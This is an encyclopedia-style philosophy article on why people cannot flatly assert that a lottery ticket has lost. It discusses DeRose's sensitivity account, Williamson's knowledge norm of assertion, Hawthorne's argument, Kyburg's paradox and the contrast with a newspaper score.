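# Lottery propositions and flat-out assertion in high-stakes and low-stakes settings

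## What is a lottery proposition, and what seems wrong with asserting one?

A lottery proposition is the proposition that a particular lottery ticket has lost, or will lose, when the person considering it has no evidence but the odds. Someone who holds one ticket out of millions may say that it has probably lost, but saying flatly that it has lost seems to go too far, however many tickets there are. Epistemologists and philosophers of language have asked why the flat statement seems wrong when the chance of error is so small. Many answer that people should state as fact only what they know.

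The usual example comes from Keith DeRose's *Knowledge, Assertion, and Lotteries* (1996), in which a person holds one of 20 million tickets, exactly one of which is a winner. The probability that hers is a loser is 0.99999995. She may say "It's probably a loser", or even "It's all but certain that it's a loser" or "It's quite certain that it's a loser", but she seems to be in no position to say "It's a loser". Doubling the number of tickets would halve her chance of winning, but "It's a loser" would sound no better.

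DeRose stipulates that the organisers have already drawn the winning number but have not announced it, which separates the lottery case from the general problem with statements about an open future. Before the draw, there may be no fact yet about which ticket wins, in which case "It's a loser" is not yet determinately true, so nobody can know it. After the draw, there are one winning ticket and 19,999,999 losing ones, but the holder of a losing ticket still seems unable to say that she has lost. Some sweepstakes work this way, or profess to ("You may already have won"). For anyone who insists that a ticket becomes a winner only at the announcement, DeRose gives another version in which the organisers have announced the number and the people talking know this, but have not yet heard what the number is.

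The stipulation also rules out another easy answer, that the problem with her assertion is its falsity. If her ticket is in fact among the losers, "It's a loser" is true when she says it.

Some philosophers use the term "lottery proposition" more broadly. Hawthorne (2004), in *Knowledge and Lotteries*, applies it to any highly probable proposition that people are nevertheless reluctant to say anyone knows. Hill and Schechter, in *Hawthorne's Lottery Puzzle and the Nature of Belief*, mention two of his examples: that nobody has stolen his car since he parked it this morning, and that he will not have a major heart attack in the near future. They credit Jonathan Vogel (1990) with the term and with the claim that such propositions are widespread. Lottery tickets make clearer examples, because everyone can work out the odds and the holder has no other evidence. The narrower sense, about tickets,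 matters most for the argument about assertion.

### Flat-out and hedged assertion

To assert something is to tell someone that it is so. English speakers normally do this with a plain declarative sentence such as "John is in his office", an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*. Saying this without qualification is a *flat-out assertion*. Saying "John is probably in his office" or "John is in his office, I think" is a *hedged assertion*, which commits the speaker to less. Hedged assertions about lottery tickets cause no difficulty.

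Writing does not always show whether a speaker is hedging or making a flat-out assertion. Nagel (2018), in *The Psychological Dimension of the Lottery Paradox*, discusses the phrase "I think", which looks like a report on the speaker's mind but usually isn't one. She cites a study by the linguist Gunther Kaltenböck in which more than 80 per cent of the parenthetical uses of "I think" marked tentativeness. With the stress on "think", "I think this lottery ticket will lose" is a hedge, and it sounds fine when everybody knows the odds. With the stress on "I", the same sentence contrasts the speaker's view with the hearer's, and it is questionable unless the speaker has private information. A ticket-holder's readiness to say "I think it lost" is therefore weak evidence that she would, or should, say "It lost".

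A statement is *assertable* for a speaker when her evidence is good enough for her to make it flat out, whether or not it would be polite or relevant. A doctor who has seen the scan has enough evidence to say that the leg is broken, even if it would be better to let the patient sit down first. "The dog won't bite" may calm a nervous child, but it isn't assertable for a speaker who knows nothing about the dog. Similarly, saying "It's a loser" of a lottery ticket might stop a friend from spending money she has not won, but that doesn't make it assertable. The complaint is that the speaker's evidence isn't good enough to say it flat out, although some philosophers disagree and trace the fault to the conventions of conversation.

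### Not knowing and not being in a position to say

People tend to judge both that the ticket-holder does not know her ticket has lost and that she should not flatly say it has. These judgements are easy to confuse, partly because the natural answer to "Is it a loser?" is "I don't know", even though the question is about the ticket and not her knowledge. But she can lack the knowledge without saying anything, whereas the second judgement is about an assertion she might make.

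DeRose's working hypothesis is that a ticket holder cannot properly assert that her ticket is a loser because she does not seem to know that it is, and anyone who asserts something flat out represents herself as knowing it. He therefore moves between discussing knowledge and discussing assertion, and leaves those who reject the hypothesis to work out which considerations apply to each.

Hill and Schechter are tempted to say that the holder of a losing ticket in a lottery of ten million can know that it will lose, and they doubt that people are as reluctant to say so as Hawthorne supposes. They also think that the constraint on assertion makes no reference to knowledge. A philosopher who accepts that the holder can know this must explain the oddness of asserting "It's a loser" by something other than ignorance. One could also grant that the holder does not know, but deny that this is why she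 should not assert it. The judgement that she does not know and the judgement that she should not assert it go together. This needs explaining, but it does not by itself settle which of them, if either, explains the other.

### The knowledge norm and its weaker relative

Those who think asserting a lottery proposition is wrong because the speaker doesn't know it can hold a stronger or a weaker version of this view. The stronger is the *knowledge norm*, which says that one must assert something only if one knows it. A man who says "The museum is shut on Mondays" as a guess breaks this rule, even if the museum turns out to be shut. Timothy Williamson, the philosopher most closely associated with the norm, thinks it is part of what makes assertion the kind of act it is, much as the rules of chess make chess the game it is. Someone who breaks the norm has still made an assertion, just as a player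 who cheats at chess is still playing.

The norm as stated makes knowledge necessary for proper assertion. Some philosophers add that knowledge is also sufficient, giving a person all the standing she needs to assert what she knows. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a separate claim. The lottery case does not bear on it directly, because the speaker in that case seems to lack knowledge.

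On the weaker version, a person who asserts something represents herself as knowing it. This describes what an assertion conveys and lays down no rule. When the man makes his remark about the museum, his listeners will assume he has found out the opening hours, although he has not mentioned himself. A knowledge norm, if there is one, would explain why they assume this, because people who take part in a practice whose rules everyone understands present themselves as following those rules. It is harder to infer a knowledge norm from the fact that speakers represent themselves as knowing. People who wear a ring on the fourth finger present themselves as married, but nobody supposes that ring-wearing is defined by a rule that only married people may do it.

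On the weaker of the two versions, a ticket-holder who says "It's a loser" says something true about the ticket but falsely conveys that she knows it. On the stronger version, she also breaks the rules of assertion. DeRose's working hypothesis requires only the weaker version, so someone could accept his treatment of the case and remain undecided about the norm.

### Closure, contextualism and invariantism

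One difficulty with saying that the ticket-holder doesn't know she will lose is that we may then have to deny that people know many ordinary things. *Closure* is the principle that if a person competently deduces something from what she knows, and believes it for that reason, she knows that too. Benton illustrates it in *Lotteries and Prefaces* with an African safari. If I know that I won't be able to afford one next year, then I can deduce, and so come to know, that I won't win a large lottery prize in the meantime. Yet people readily grant that I know about the safari and deny that I know about the lottery. Hawthorne builds his book around this pattern. Either ordinary people know less about their future finances than they suppose, or they know more about lotteries, or closure fails, or something in the way they talk about knowledge obscures the answer.

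Closure has a single-premise form and a stronger multi-premise form. The multi-premise form is more contested because small risks add up. Hill and Schechter point out that two propositions can each have a probability of 0.9 while their conjunction has a probability of only 0.8, and conclude that a person can know each of many things without being able to know all of them together.

Philosophers also disagree about what determines how strong a person's *epistemic position* must be for "She knows" to be true. Her epistemic position with regard to a proposition is how good her evidence, reasons and methods are. According to *contextualism*, the speaker's context sets the standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Contextualism* includes an example from Hector-Neri Castañeda, in which what counts as knowing that Columbus discovered America on 12 October 1492 may differ between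 a television quiz and a dispute with a famous historian who argues for 11 October. A contextualist can say that the quizmaster speaks truly when he says that a contestant knows the date, and that a scholar in the dispute also speaks truly when she says that the same contestant does not. They do not contradict each other, just as two people on the telephone do not when one says "It's raining here" and the other says "It isn't raining here". Contextualism is a theory of what sentences containing "know" mean, not the view that knowledge itself comes and goes with the conversation.

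According to *invariantism*, by contrast, "know" expresses the same relation in every speaker's context. So if the quizmaster says that the contestant knows the date, and the scholar says at the same moment that the contestant doesn't, they can't both be right. Invariantists can still disagree about what knowing requires. According to one variety, *subject-sensitive invariantism*, whether someone knows a proposition depends partly on her practical situation, and in particular on the *stakes*, meaning how much would be lost by relying on the proposition if it turned out false. On this view, a contestant who knows the date in a friendly game might not know it if she stood to lose her house by answering wrongly, no matter who is describing her.

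### Kyburg's paradox

The problem about asserting lottery propositions is distinct from what philosophers usually call "the lottery paradox", which goes back to Henry Kyburg's work of 1961 and concerns rational acceptance, or belief. Suppose it is rational to accept any proposition whose probability is above some threshold, say 0.99. In a fair lottery with 101 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a probability of about 0.9901 of losing, so it is rational to accept of each ticket that it will lose. If it is also rational to accept the conjunction of things one rationally accepts, it is rational to accept that every ticket will lose. But it is also rational to accept that one of them will win. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because for any threshold below 1, a large enough lottery produces the same contradiction.

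Kyburg kept the first step and gave up the principle about conjunctions. Others object to the first step. Olsson (2006), in *Levi and the Lottery*, contrasts Kyburg's view with Isaac Levi's. Kyburg holds that accepting "ticket *i* will not win" is as rational as accepting any statistical hypothesis, whereas Levi holds that suspending judgement about a fair lottery is as rational as suspending judgement ever is. Harman (1973), in *Thought*, argues that belief must be something other than a high degree of confidence, because we do not ordinarily say that someone who gives each participant a probability above 0.99 of losing inconsistently believes of each one that he or she will lose.

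None of this would dispose of the ticket-holder. Kyburg's contradiction appears only when someone puts together beliefs about many tickets, while "It's a loser" sounds wrong about a single ticket, before anyone has thought about the rest. Nor would it be enough to show that believing a lottery proposition is rational, because a rational belief may fall short of knowledge. (Denying that the holder even believes that she has lost would make her reticence easy to explain, but DeRose thinks the denial a mistake.)

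Nelkin's *The lottery paradox, knowledge and rationality* (2000) separates a version of the paradox about rational belief from a version about knowledge. Nagel observes that philosophers disagree about whether it is intuitively rational to believe that one's ticket has lost, but almost all find it intuitive that one does not know it. She reports experiments by John Turri and Ori Friedman in which about 90 per cent of participants said that a person thinking of buying a ticket did not know that it would lose, and about 80 per cent said that the same person was justified in believing that it would. Nagel warns that some participants may have taken "justified" in a practical sense, to mean that the belief was a sensible one to have. Even allowing for that, most people seem willing to call a belief reasonable while denying that it is knowledge.

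### Where the problem came from

Philosophers connected assertion with knowledge before they became interested in lotteries. G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do", even though it could easily be true. His explanation, published in his *Commonplace Book* (1962), was that a person who asserts something implies that she knows it. Peter Unger defended the idea at length in *Ignorance* (1975), partly by pointing out that people ask speakers "How do you know?" even when the speakers have said nothing about knowing.

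In 1968 Gilbert Harman contrasted a ticket-holder with someone who learns a fact from an eyewitness or a newspaper. He argued that the newspaper reader can infer the fact as the best explanation of her evidence, while the ticket-holder can infer only that she will probably lose. In 1992 V. H. Dudman argued that even the slightest uncertainty rules out a flat-out assertion, however high the probability. In 1996 DeRose used Moore's and Unger's idea to treat two questions as a single puzzle: why the ticket-holder doesn't know that she will lose, and why it is improper for her to assert it. In the same year Williamson published a defence of the knowledge norm in which the lottery case played an important part.

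Most of what they disagreed about is still open. Does the oddness of "It's a loser" support a rule that one must know what one asserts, or would a less demanding rule, combined with facts about conversation, predict the same thing? Why does the ticket-holder seem not to know that the ticket has lost, when a newspaper reader seems to know last night's score from a report that is more likely to be wrong? Do people ever say flatly, and properly, that a ticket has lost? High stakes can also make a speaker hold back. Someone who would casually say that the bank is open on Saturday may hesitate when a missed payment would ruin her, though her evidence is no worse. Do the lottery and bank cases have the same explanation, and can contextualists or invariantists give it?

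## How does the lottery case support a knowledge norm of assertion?

Timothy Williamson gave the best-known argument from lotteries to the knowledge norm in *Knowing and asserting* (1996), and revised it for chapter 11 of *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2002, first published in 2000). He supposes that assertion has just one rule, of the form "One must: assert *p* only if *p* has *C*", and asks what the property *C* is. It could be truth, having a certain amount of evidence in its favour, or being something the speaker knows. Nobody has written the rule down, so he tests the candidates by seeing which predicts people's complaints about particular assertions.

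His lottery example resembles DeRose's, in that the organisers have made the draw but not announced the result. This time the speaker is a friend of the ticket-holder. He has no inside information, but he tells her "Your ticket did not win", without saying that he is going by the odds. Her ticket did in fact lose. Williamson finds the friend's grounds quite inadequate for a flat-out assertion, however many tickets there were. When she finds out what his grounds were, she may feel some resentment, because he presented himself as having an authority that he lacked. Williamson calls this cheating. (He makes an exception for a jocular "Come off it, your ticket didn't win", because she can hear from the tone that her friend isn't asserting it flat out.)

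The resentment is weaker evidence than the judgement about the friend's grounds. John Williams, in *Assertion and Its Many Norms*, suggests that she may just think it rude of him to remind her of her bad luck. Even if she resents his grounds, he may have misled her only into thinking that he had something better than the odds, such as a quick look at the results in the newspaper, which could fall short of knowledge. So the resentment suggests that the odds aren't enough, but it doesn't show what would be.

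### Why a rule requiring truth doesn't explain it

The simplest rule would be that one must assert only what is true. The friend obeyed that rule, since the ticket had lost. But someone who accepts it can still criticise him, because a rule that requires truth also gives people a reason to have evidence. Williamson compares it to a rule against burying people who aren't dead. Anyone subject to that rule shouldn't bury a man without evidence that he is dead, even if he turns out to be dead. How much evidence one needs depends on how bad a mistake would be, so people should take more care to avoid killing someone than to avoid offending someone.

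The friend has excellent evidence, so the truth rule can condemn his assertion only if asserting something false is so bad that one shouldn't run even a one-in-a-million risk of it. Williamson adds details that make this implausible. Both friends know that the organisers will announce the result within a few minutes, and the ticket-holder doesn't much care whether she has won. If the friend turned out to be wrong, she would at worst briefly believe something false about a matter of little interest to her. People don't usually blame anyone for running a tiny risk of that. Yet Williamson thinks she could still insist that he had no business saying it, and that the natural way to put her complaint would be "But you didn't know that my ticket hadn't won!" He thinks it would also be cheating to say as gossip, "Mr Jones won nothing in the lottery again last week", merely because it is so probable.

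This part of the argument works only if the assertion still seems wrong after Williamson removes nearly everything that could make an error matter. Anyone who finds the remark about Mr Jones acceptable has no reason here to give up the truth rule. Hill and Schechter, among others, think such remarks are often proper. Defenders of the truth rule can also try to explain what is wrong with the remark by the conventions of conversation. But if the remark is improper and the truth rule can't explain why, the rule of assertion must directly require something of the speaker's epistemic position.

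In *Probability and Assertion*, Dudman used lotteries to argue against the view that a statement is assertable just when it seems highly probable. The probability that a given ticket will lose is exact, and one can raise it as far as one likes by adding tickets. Dudman reported that he would still dissent from "My ticket won't win", since he wouldn't have bought the ticket unless he thought it might win. He also considered a simpler case, in which a speaker says "Booth almost certainly shot Lincoln" but refuses to say "Booth shot Lincoln". He found this case persuasive but inconclusive, because the probability might be high enough for the hedged assertion but not quite high enough for the flat one. He concluded that probability doesn't govern assertion, and suggested that in such cases the speaker must be able to rule out the contrary possibility. He did not argue for a knowledge norm.

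### Asserting that every ticket lost

A high-probability rule would also let a speaker assert a set of statements that she knows can't all be true. Suppose the only rule of assertion were that one must assert only what has a probability of at least 0.999 on one's evidence. In a lottery with 10,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.9999 probability of having lost, so a speaker may say "Ticket 1 lost", "Ticket 2 lost", and so on up to "Ticket 10,000 lost". She may also say that one of the tickets won, because she knows that it did. As in Kyburg's paradox, raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because a larger lottery gives the same result. A threshold of *t* requires at least 1/(1 − *t*) tickets, which means 1,000 for a threshold of 0.999 and a million for 0.999999.

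This is uncomfortable, but it doesn't refute the rule. Exactly one of her 10,000 statements about particular tickets is false, and a newspaper with that error rate would be very accurate. The rule leads to a contradiction only if we add a counterpart of the conjunction principle that Kyburg gave up, which says that if a speaker may assert *p* and may assert *q*, then she may assert "*p* and *q*". Applied repeatedly, this principle permits her to assert that all 10,000 tickets lost. That has zero probability, so the rule also forbids her to assert it.

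Someone who believes in the threshold has to deny the conjunction principle. The probability that *k* particular tickets all lost is 1 − *k*/10,000. For ten tickets this is 0.999, which just passes, and for eleven it is 0.9989, which fails. So the speaker may say of each of eleven tickets that it lost, but not that all eleven did.

The conjunction principle says that if a person may assert each of several claims, she may also assert their conjunction. Saying "Ticket 1 lost. Ticket 2 lost" seems very little different from saying "Ticket 1 lost and ticket 2 lost", and it would be strange if a full stop could determine whether the assertions were proper. But small risks add up. Hill and Schechter consider the conjunction of everything a person takes herself to know. She has good reason to believe each part, but she also knows that she sometimes makes mistakes, and they think it would be the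 height of arrogance to infer the whole. If she may assert each part but not the whole, the principle is false. Williamson discusses another rule of assertion for which the principle fails, and calls this consequence "disturbing, but not clearly absurd".

Williamson brings up the every-ticket argument only because a defender of the truth rule might use it to explain what is wrong with asserting that a single ticket lost, and he thinks it can't explain that. He imagines an enormous pile of chocolates, exactly one of which is contaminated. It is reasonable to eat one, even though there is an equally good reason to eat any of the others and anyone who ate them all would be sick. Similarly, it would be disastrous to assert of every ticket that it lost, but that doesn't show what is wrong with asserting it of one. The single assertion also seems improper even if the holder's ticket is slightly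 less likely to win than any other, which gives her better grounds for saying that it lost than she would have for any other ticket.

The knowledge norm stops the series at "Ticket 1 lost" if the speaker doesn't know that ticket 1 lost. If the odds could give her this knowledge about each losing ticket, she would break the norm only once in her 10,000 statements, when she came to the winning ticket, and she wouldn't be able to tell when that was. So the norm rules out lottery assertions only with the added premise that the odds don't give the speaker knowledge.

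### From high probability to knowledge

Williamson uses a second lottery to answer the objection that all this has no bearing on assertions about anything other than lotteries. In it, you have no evidence on some question, such as whether the first of two obscure lakes is deeper than the second. An expert who knows the answer sells a million tickets. Instead of announcing the winner, she gives each player a slip of paper. The winner's slip has the true answer on it and every other slip has the false one. Yours reads "The first lake is not deeper". This is false unless you have won, so on your evidence there is a 999,999 in a million probability that the first lake is deeper. Williamson thinks you still can't assert that it is. You are sure that the first lake is deeper if and only if your ticket lost, so if you could assert that it is deeper, you could go on to assert that your ticket lost,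 which you can't do.

Like the every-ticket argument, this argument needs a principle about what a speaker may assert on the basis of other things she may assert. But the principle is much safer here, because the risk of error does not accumulate. Nobody doubts how the expert's lottery works, so "The first lake is deeper" and "My ticket lost" have exactly the same probability. A philosopher who rejects the conjunction principle can still accept this one. Since the expert could have chosen almost any question, it seems that almost nothing becomes assertable merely by being highly probable.

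It doesn't follow that only knowledge makes things assertable. Williamson considers the view that a person may sometimes assert the conclusion of an inference to the best explanation without knowing it. On this view, a detective might be in a position to assert that the gardener did it, since this best explains the clues, even if this were less probable than a given lottery ticket's having lost. Williamson admits that the view is consistent but finds it implausible. He assumes that if a speaker has enough evidence to assert one thing, she also has enough to assert anything more probable on that evidence. Together with his judgement about lotteries, this implies that nobody is ever in a position to assert anything with a probability below 1.

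That sounds like scepticism, since hardly anything people say about the world seems to have a probability of 1. DeRose observes that even newspapers occasionally print the wrong basketball score. Williamson avoids the sceptical conclusion by holding that a person's evidence is just what she knows. If a reader knows from the paper that the Bulls won, then "The Bulls won" is part of her evidence, and its probability on her evidence is trivially 1. She may still be unwilling to bet her life on it, and she could lose the knowledge, for instance by reading a correction the next day. But while she has it, she can assert the score, whereas the ticket-holder can't assert that her ticket has lost, because she doesn't know that it has.

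This is the most contentious step in the argument. Hill and Schechter distinguish the probability of something given what a person knows from its probability given her evidence, and note that only someone who shares Williamson's account of evidence will treat these as the same. On a more ordinary understanding of probability, the newspaper case looks like a counterexample to his assumption. The score is less likely to be right than the ticket is to have lost, but the reader can assert the score and the ticket-holder can't assert that she lost. Even described this way, the cases show that the kind of evidence matters as well as its strength. Knowledge is one candidate for what the newspaper reader has and the ticket-holder lacks, but we need a further reason to choose it.

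### Challenges, prompts and "I don't know"

Williamson finds a further reason in how people respond to assertions generally. He points out that "How do you know?", a question Unger had drawn attention to, presupposes that the speaker knows. By contrast, "Where did you read that?" isn't normally an appropriate response, because a person needn't have read something to assert it. If a speaker could properly assert things she didn't know, it would be hard to see why having no answer to "How do you know?" should embarrass her. Someone who says "It lost" because of the odds has no good answer. She can mention the millions of other tickets, but her hearer can then reply, "So you don't know that. It's just very likely."

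Turri (2016), in *Knowledge and the Norm of Assertion*, ranks responses to an assertion by how aggressive they are. "How do you know?" is a mild challenge, "Do you really know that?" is ruder, and "You don't know that!" is ruder still. He explains this ranking by supposing that knowledge is what gives a speaker the authority to assert something. The mild question invites her to show her authority, the ruder one openly questions it, and the rudest response denies that she has it. She can also defend an assertion by citing her knowledge. If someone tells her that she is in no position to say that the ticket lost, she can fully answer the complaint by replying that she knows it did because she has checked the number.

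People also mention knowledge when they ask for assertions and when they decline to make them. "Do you know what time it is?" gets the same response as "What time is it?", much as "Can you pass the salt?" works as a request for the salt. A ticket-holder can decline to say whether her ticket lost by answering "I don't know", even though nobody asked whether she knew. Turri takes her to be telling the questioner that she lacks the standing to answer.

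Williams isn't convinced by such evidence. He notes that "What time do you think it is?" also gets people to tell the time, and that someone who answers "Sorry, but I can't say" may mean only that she has no justified belief about it. That may be right about the time of day, but it doesn't fit the lottery very well. A ticket-holder who knows the odds seems to have a justified belief that she has lost, or at least most people say so in experiments. She can answer "Do you think it lost?" with "Yes, almost certainly," but it is still natural for her to answer "Did it lose?" with "I don't know." So she seems to be disclaiming something more than a justified belief.

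The norm of assertion might require something stronger than knowledge. Williams reports an objection from Kvanvig, in *Assertion, Knowledge, and Lotteries*, that people also challenge assertions by asking "Are you certain?" If challenges reveal the norm of assertion, this one suggests that speakers must be certain of what they say. "It lost, but I'm not certain that it did" sounds bad too, and Vollet (2020) defends a certainty norm. Williamson replies that people dislike separating knowledge from certainty, but that when they do, assertion requires knowledge rather than certainty. A speaker can properly say that something is so while adding that by Descartes's standards she cannot be absolutely certain of it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "Do you know whether it lost?" can also open a conversation in place of "Did it lose?", whereas "Are you certain that it lost?"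 usually makes sense only after somebody has said that it did. These replies slightly favour knowledge over certainty. The lottery case doesn't help decide between them, because the ticket-holder seems to have neither.

### "It lost, but I don't know that it did"

Moore's absurd remark about dogs has a counterpart for lottery tickets, "It lost, but I don't know that it did", and the knowledge norm explains exactly what is wrong with it. To assert the sentence properly, the speaker would have to know it, and anyone who knows a conjunction knows both parts, so she would have to know that the ticket lost. The second part would also have to be true, since nobody can know something false, but it is true only if she doesn't know that the ticket lost. She can't meet both requirements, so nobody can assert the sentence without breaking the norm, even though it may well be true.

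A high-probability rule has no such explanation. Take the 10,000-ticket lottery again, and suppose the speaker is sure that she doesn't know the result. The probability that the ticket lost and that she doesn't know it did is then 0.9999, which is above the threshold of 0.999, so the rule would permit her to assert the sentence. This seems a more serious problem for the rule than the every-ticket argument, because it involves one ticket and one sentence and needs no principle about combining separate assertions.

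Williams thinks such sentences are not always improper. Asked whether the trains are running, a man might reply, "They are running. But don't quote me, I don't know it for a fact." This sounds all right, but the man may be weakening his first sentence with his second, as he could have done by adding "I think". Or he may be raising the standard as he goes along, so that "know it for a fact" requires more than he needed for the plain assertion. Williamson restricts his argument to sentences uttered within a single context, and says the result might be acceptable if the standard for knowledge goes up halfway through. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the evidence harder to use, because a defender of the norm now has to say when the standard has gone up without relying on the fact that the sentence sounds fine.

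The absurdity also has other possible explanations. Hill and Schechter argue that a rule requiring justified belief would forbid nearly all such assertions, and Simion, in *Assertion, Knowledge and Rational Credibility*, reports a similar claim for a rule of rational credibility. The lottery case therefore supports the knowledge norm only if that norm explains the absurdity better than weaker rules can.

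### Hawthorne's argument in the other direction

Williamson takes it to be intuitively clear that the speaker doesn't know that the ticket lost, and argues from this towards the knowledge norm. Hawthorne's *Knowledge and Lotteries* supplies the materials for an argument in the other direction, from the norm to the conclusion that people don't know lottery propositions. Hill and Schechter reconstruct this argument after quoting his observation that it is "typically out of place" to declare outright that someone won't win the lottery, and his statement of the norm, which he finds plausible quite apart from lotteries. If people don't know lottery propositions, and realise that they don't, the norm explains why they don't assert them. Hawthorne considers and rejects two alternative explanations based on conventions of conversation.

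Williamson uses the speaker's ignorance to support the norm, and Hawthorne's argument uses the norm to support the speaker's ignorance, so together they may look circular. Hill and Schechter suggest a more charitable reading, which treats the norm and the ignorance as one hypothesis that explains why people hold back from asserting lottery propositions. This is no more circular than explaining a wet floor by supposing that it rained and somebody left the window open. But on this reading, people's reluctance supports the two claims jointly. Someone who has independent reasons to accept one claim can use the reluctance to support the other, but nobody can count it as separate evidence for each.

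It also means that the argument will not persuade someone who thinks, as Hill and Schechter are tempted to, that the ticket-holder knows she has lost. Most people judge that she doesn't know, but that doesn't explain why she doesn't know when the newspaper reader does.

Even if we grant that she doesn't know, there is a further difficulty, because she can also easily tell that she doesn't. A rule that one must assert only what one rationally believes one knows would therefore forbid "It lost" just as the knowledge norm does. To separate the two rules, we need a speaker who reasonably but mistakenly thinks she knows something. Williamson imagines a person who looks out of the window in winter and says that there is snow outside, when in fact a film crew has covered the ground with white foam. This assertion satisfies the weaker rule but violates the knowledge norm. Williamson sides with the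 knowledge norm because he considers the assertion reasonable but still faulty, a reason that comes from false assertions rather than from lotteries.

### Necessary but not sufficient

If the argument works, it shows that a speaker must know something to assert it properly, but not that knowing it is enough. To find out whether it is enough, we would have to ask whether people who know something may always assert it.

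Jennifer Lackey has argued that knowing something does not always entitle a speaker to assert it. In an example that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, a doctor has to give a patient his test results after only a brief word with a colleague, who told her that the patient has pancreatic cancer. She knows the diagnosis but nothing else about the results. Lackey thinks the doctor is in no position, as an expert, to tell the patient flatly that he has cancer. Other philosophers disagree, and the problem may be what patients expect from doctors rather than what assertion requires. Even if Lackey is right, her point does not affect the lottery argument.

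Williamson holds that the knowledge rule is the only rule of assertion, so anyone who knows something satisfies the rule for asserting it, although she may still be rude or irrelevant. The claim that knowledge is sufficient in this sense depends on his assumption that there is only one rule, which the lottery case does not support.

Hawthorne's argument also depends on whether knowledge is sufficient for proper assertion or only necessary. If it is sufficient, and the ticket-holder can't properly assert that she lost, then she doesn't know that she lost. If it is only necessary, this doesn't follow, just as a restaurant that serves only people wearing shoes may still turn away someone in shoes. A review of Hawthorne's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews criticizes him for being casual about whether his principle gives a necessary condition, a sufficient one or both. Yet its own objection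 to the view that people know their tickets will lose is the question, "If I know my ticket will lose, why can't I assert it will lose?" This question is awkward only for someone who thinks that knowledge is sufficient. A philosopher could accept that people must know what they assert, hold that the ticket-holder does know she has lost, and say that her assertion is improper for some other reason.

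## Why does a losing ticket seem unknown when a newspaper score seems known?

Suppose a woman's only source for last night's basketball is her morning paper, which gives the score as Knicks 83, Bulls 95. If a friend asks whether the Bulls won, she can say "Yes, they did" without adding "probably", and she seems to know that they won. Yet DeRose, whose example this is, recalls that his own paper has several times swapped the two teams' scores. Someone with one ticket in a lottery of 20 million doesn't seem to know that she has lost, even though she is less likely to be mistaken than the newspaper reader. If the paper gets one score in 10,000 wrong, the reader is 2,000 times as likely to be mistaken about the game as the ticket-holder is to be mistaken in thinking that she has lost.

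DeRose tries to explain why people make these judgements, and leaves open whether they are right. He considers ordinary conversations, in which nobody is pressing sceptical doubts. Even then, the ticket-holder hesitates to claim to know that the ticket lost. A determined sceptic might get the newspaper reader to retreat to "Well, they probably won", but could also make people wonder whether they know that they have hands.

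### What she would believe if she were wrong

DeRose explains the difference by asking what each person would believe if the facts were different. If the ticket had won, the ticket-holder would still believe that she had lost, because the organisers haven't announced the number and her evidence would be the same. If the Bulls had lost, the paper would almost certainly have printed a losing score, and the reader would have believed that instead. So the reader's belief is *sensitive*, meaning that she would not hold it if it were false, but the ticket-holder's belief isn't. DeRose suggests that people tend to deny that someone knows a thing when they think she would believe it even if it were false.

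Whether the ticket-holder's belief is sensitive depends on what she would believe if she had won. Adding tickets to the lottery makes her belief less likely to be wrong, but it doesn't change what she would believe if she had won. This would explain why "It's a loser" sounds no better in a lottery with 40 million tickets than in one with 20 million.

Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick had earlier built conditions like this into their definitions of knowledge, which forced them to say that closure fails. DeRose thinks that is a serious drawback. He claims only to have found something that stops people from judging that a person knows, not a definition of knowledge. Pynn (2013), in *Assertibility and Sensitivity*, proposes that people should assert only what they sensitively believe. For example, when his wife tells him on the phone that she is at work, there is some chance that she isn't, but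 if she weren't, she wouldn't have told him that she was. So he may say that she is at work. His rule forbids "It's a loser" whether or not the ticket-holder knows that she has lost.

DeRose supports his explanation with the case where the ticket-holder hears the winning number on the radio and sees that it isn't hers. People now judge that she knows she has lost, even though the announcer might have misread the number and she might still have won. If tiny chances of error rule out knowledge before the announcement, they should also rule it out afterwards. DeRose explains the difference by saying that her belief has become sensitive. If her ticket had won, the announcer would almost certainly have read out her number, and she would now believe that she had won, or at least be checking her ticket again.

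The announcement also makes it much less likely that she has won, but if a lottery's size really makes no difference, that alone doesn't explain why she now seems to know she lost. To have won, she must have beaten odds of 20 million to one, and the announcer must have made a mistake. If announcers misread one number in 10,000, the chance of both is about one in 200 billion. A lottery with 200 billion tickets would give her the same chance without any announcement, and on the same assumption about size, she still wouldn't seem to know.

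### Lotteries without winners and newspapers with misprints

People often explain the contrast by saying that some ticket just like the losing one, in every way that matters, will win. A newspaper reader, however, has no reason to think that a copy just like hers has the score wrong. DeRose tests this explanation by considering a lottery with no winner, and then a print run that includes a copy with the wrong score.

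In DeRose's no-winner case, a billionaire holds a one-time lottery. A million people receive numbered tickets, and the organisers draw one number at random from 100 million. If it matches somebody's ticket, that person wins a fortune, and otherwise nobody gets anything. Each ticket-holder has one chance in 100 million of winning, and the chance that anybody has won is one in 100. A ticket-holder should therefore think that all the tickets have very probably lost. DeRose finds that she still doesn't seem to know that hers has lost, and can't flatly assert that it has.

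Even in this lottery, some number comes up, and it might have been hers. DeRose therefore describes another lottery, with a million tickets and a million matching balls, in which the machine has a 0.99 probability of picking no ball. Each ticket again has one chance in 100 million of winning. It still doesn't seem to him that a ticket-holder knows she has lost, and he uses this case against David Lewis's explanation, which relies on how closely winning would resemble what actually happened.

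In the newspaper lottery, a paper adopts a new printing procedure that removes most of the usual errors but reverses all the scores in exactly one copy of each edition of more than a million. Nobody can easily tell which copy it is. The readers know this and are pleased, because the scores they read are now more likely to be right. DeRose thinks that a reader asked whether the Bulls won would still say "Yes, they did", and would also say she knew. He is sure that almost all speakers would agree, but he offers no survey.

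The possibility of a misprint seems to make the puzzle worse. If a reader can know that the Bulls won even though one copy in a million has the score wrong, it is unclear why a one-in-a-million chance of winning should keep a ticket holder from knowing that her ticket lost. DeRose answers that "My ticket lost" should be compared with "My copy isn't the misprinted one", not with "The Bulls won". People would deny knowing that their copy isn't the misprinted one, and this belief isn't sensitive, since a reader would still hold it if her copy were misprinted. The belief that the Bulls won is sensitive, because if they had lost, her copy would almost certainly have said so.

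The ordinary lottery also has a counterpart to "The Bulls won", similar to the safari in Benton's example. Suppose someone owes a friend so much money that she could repay it this year only if she had won the lottery. If the friend asks whether she will be able to, she can simply say "No", without adding "unless I've won the lottery".

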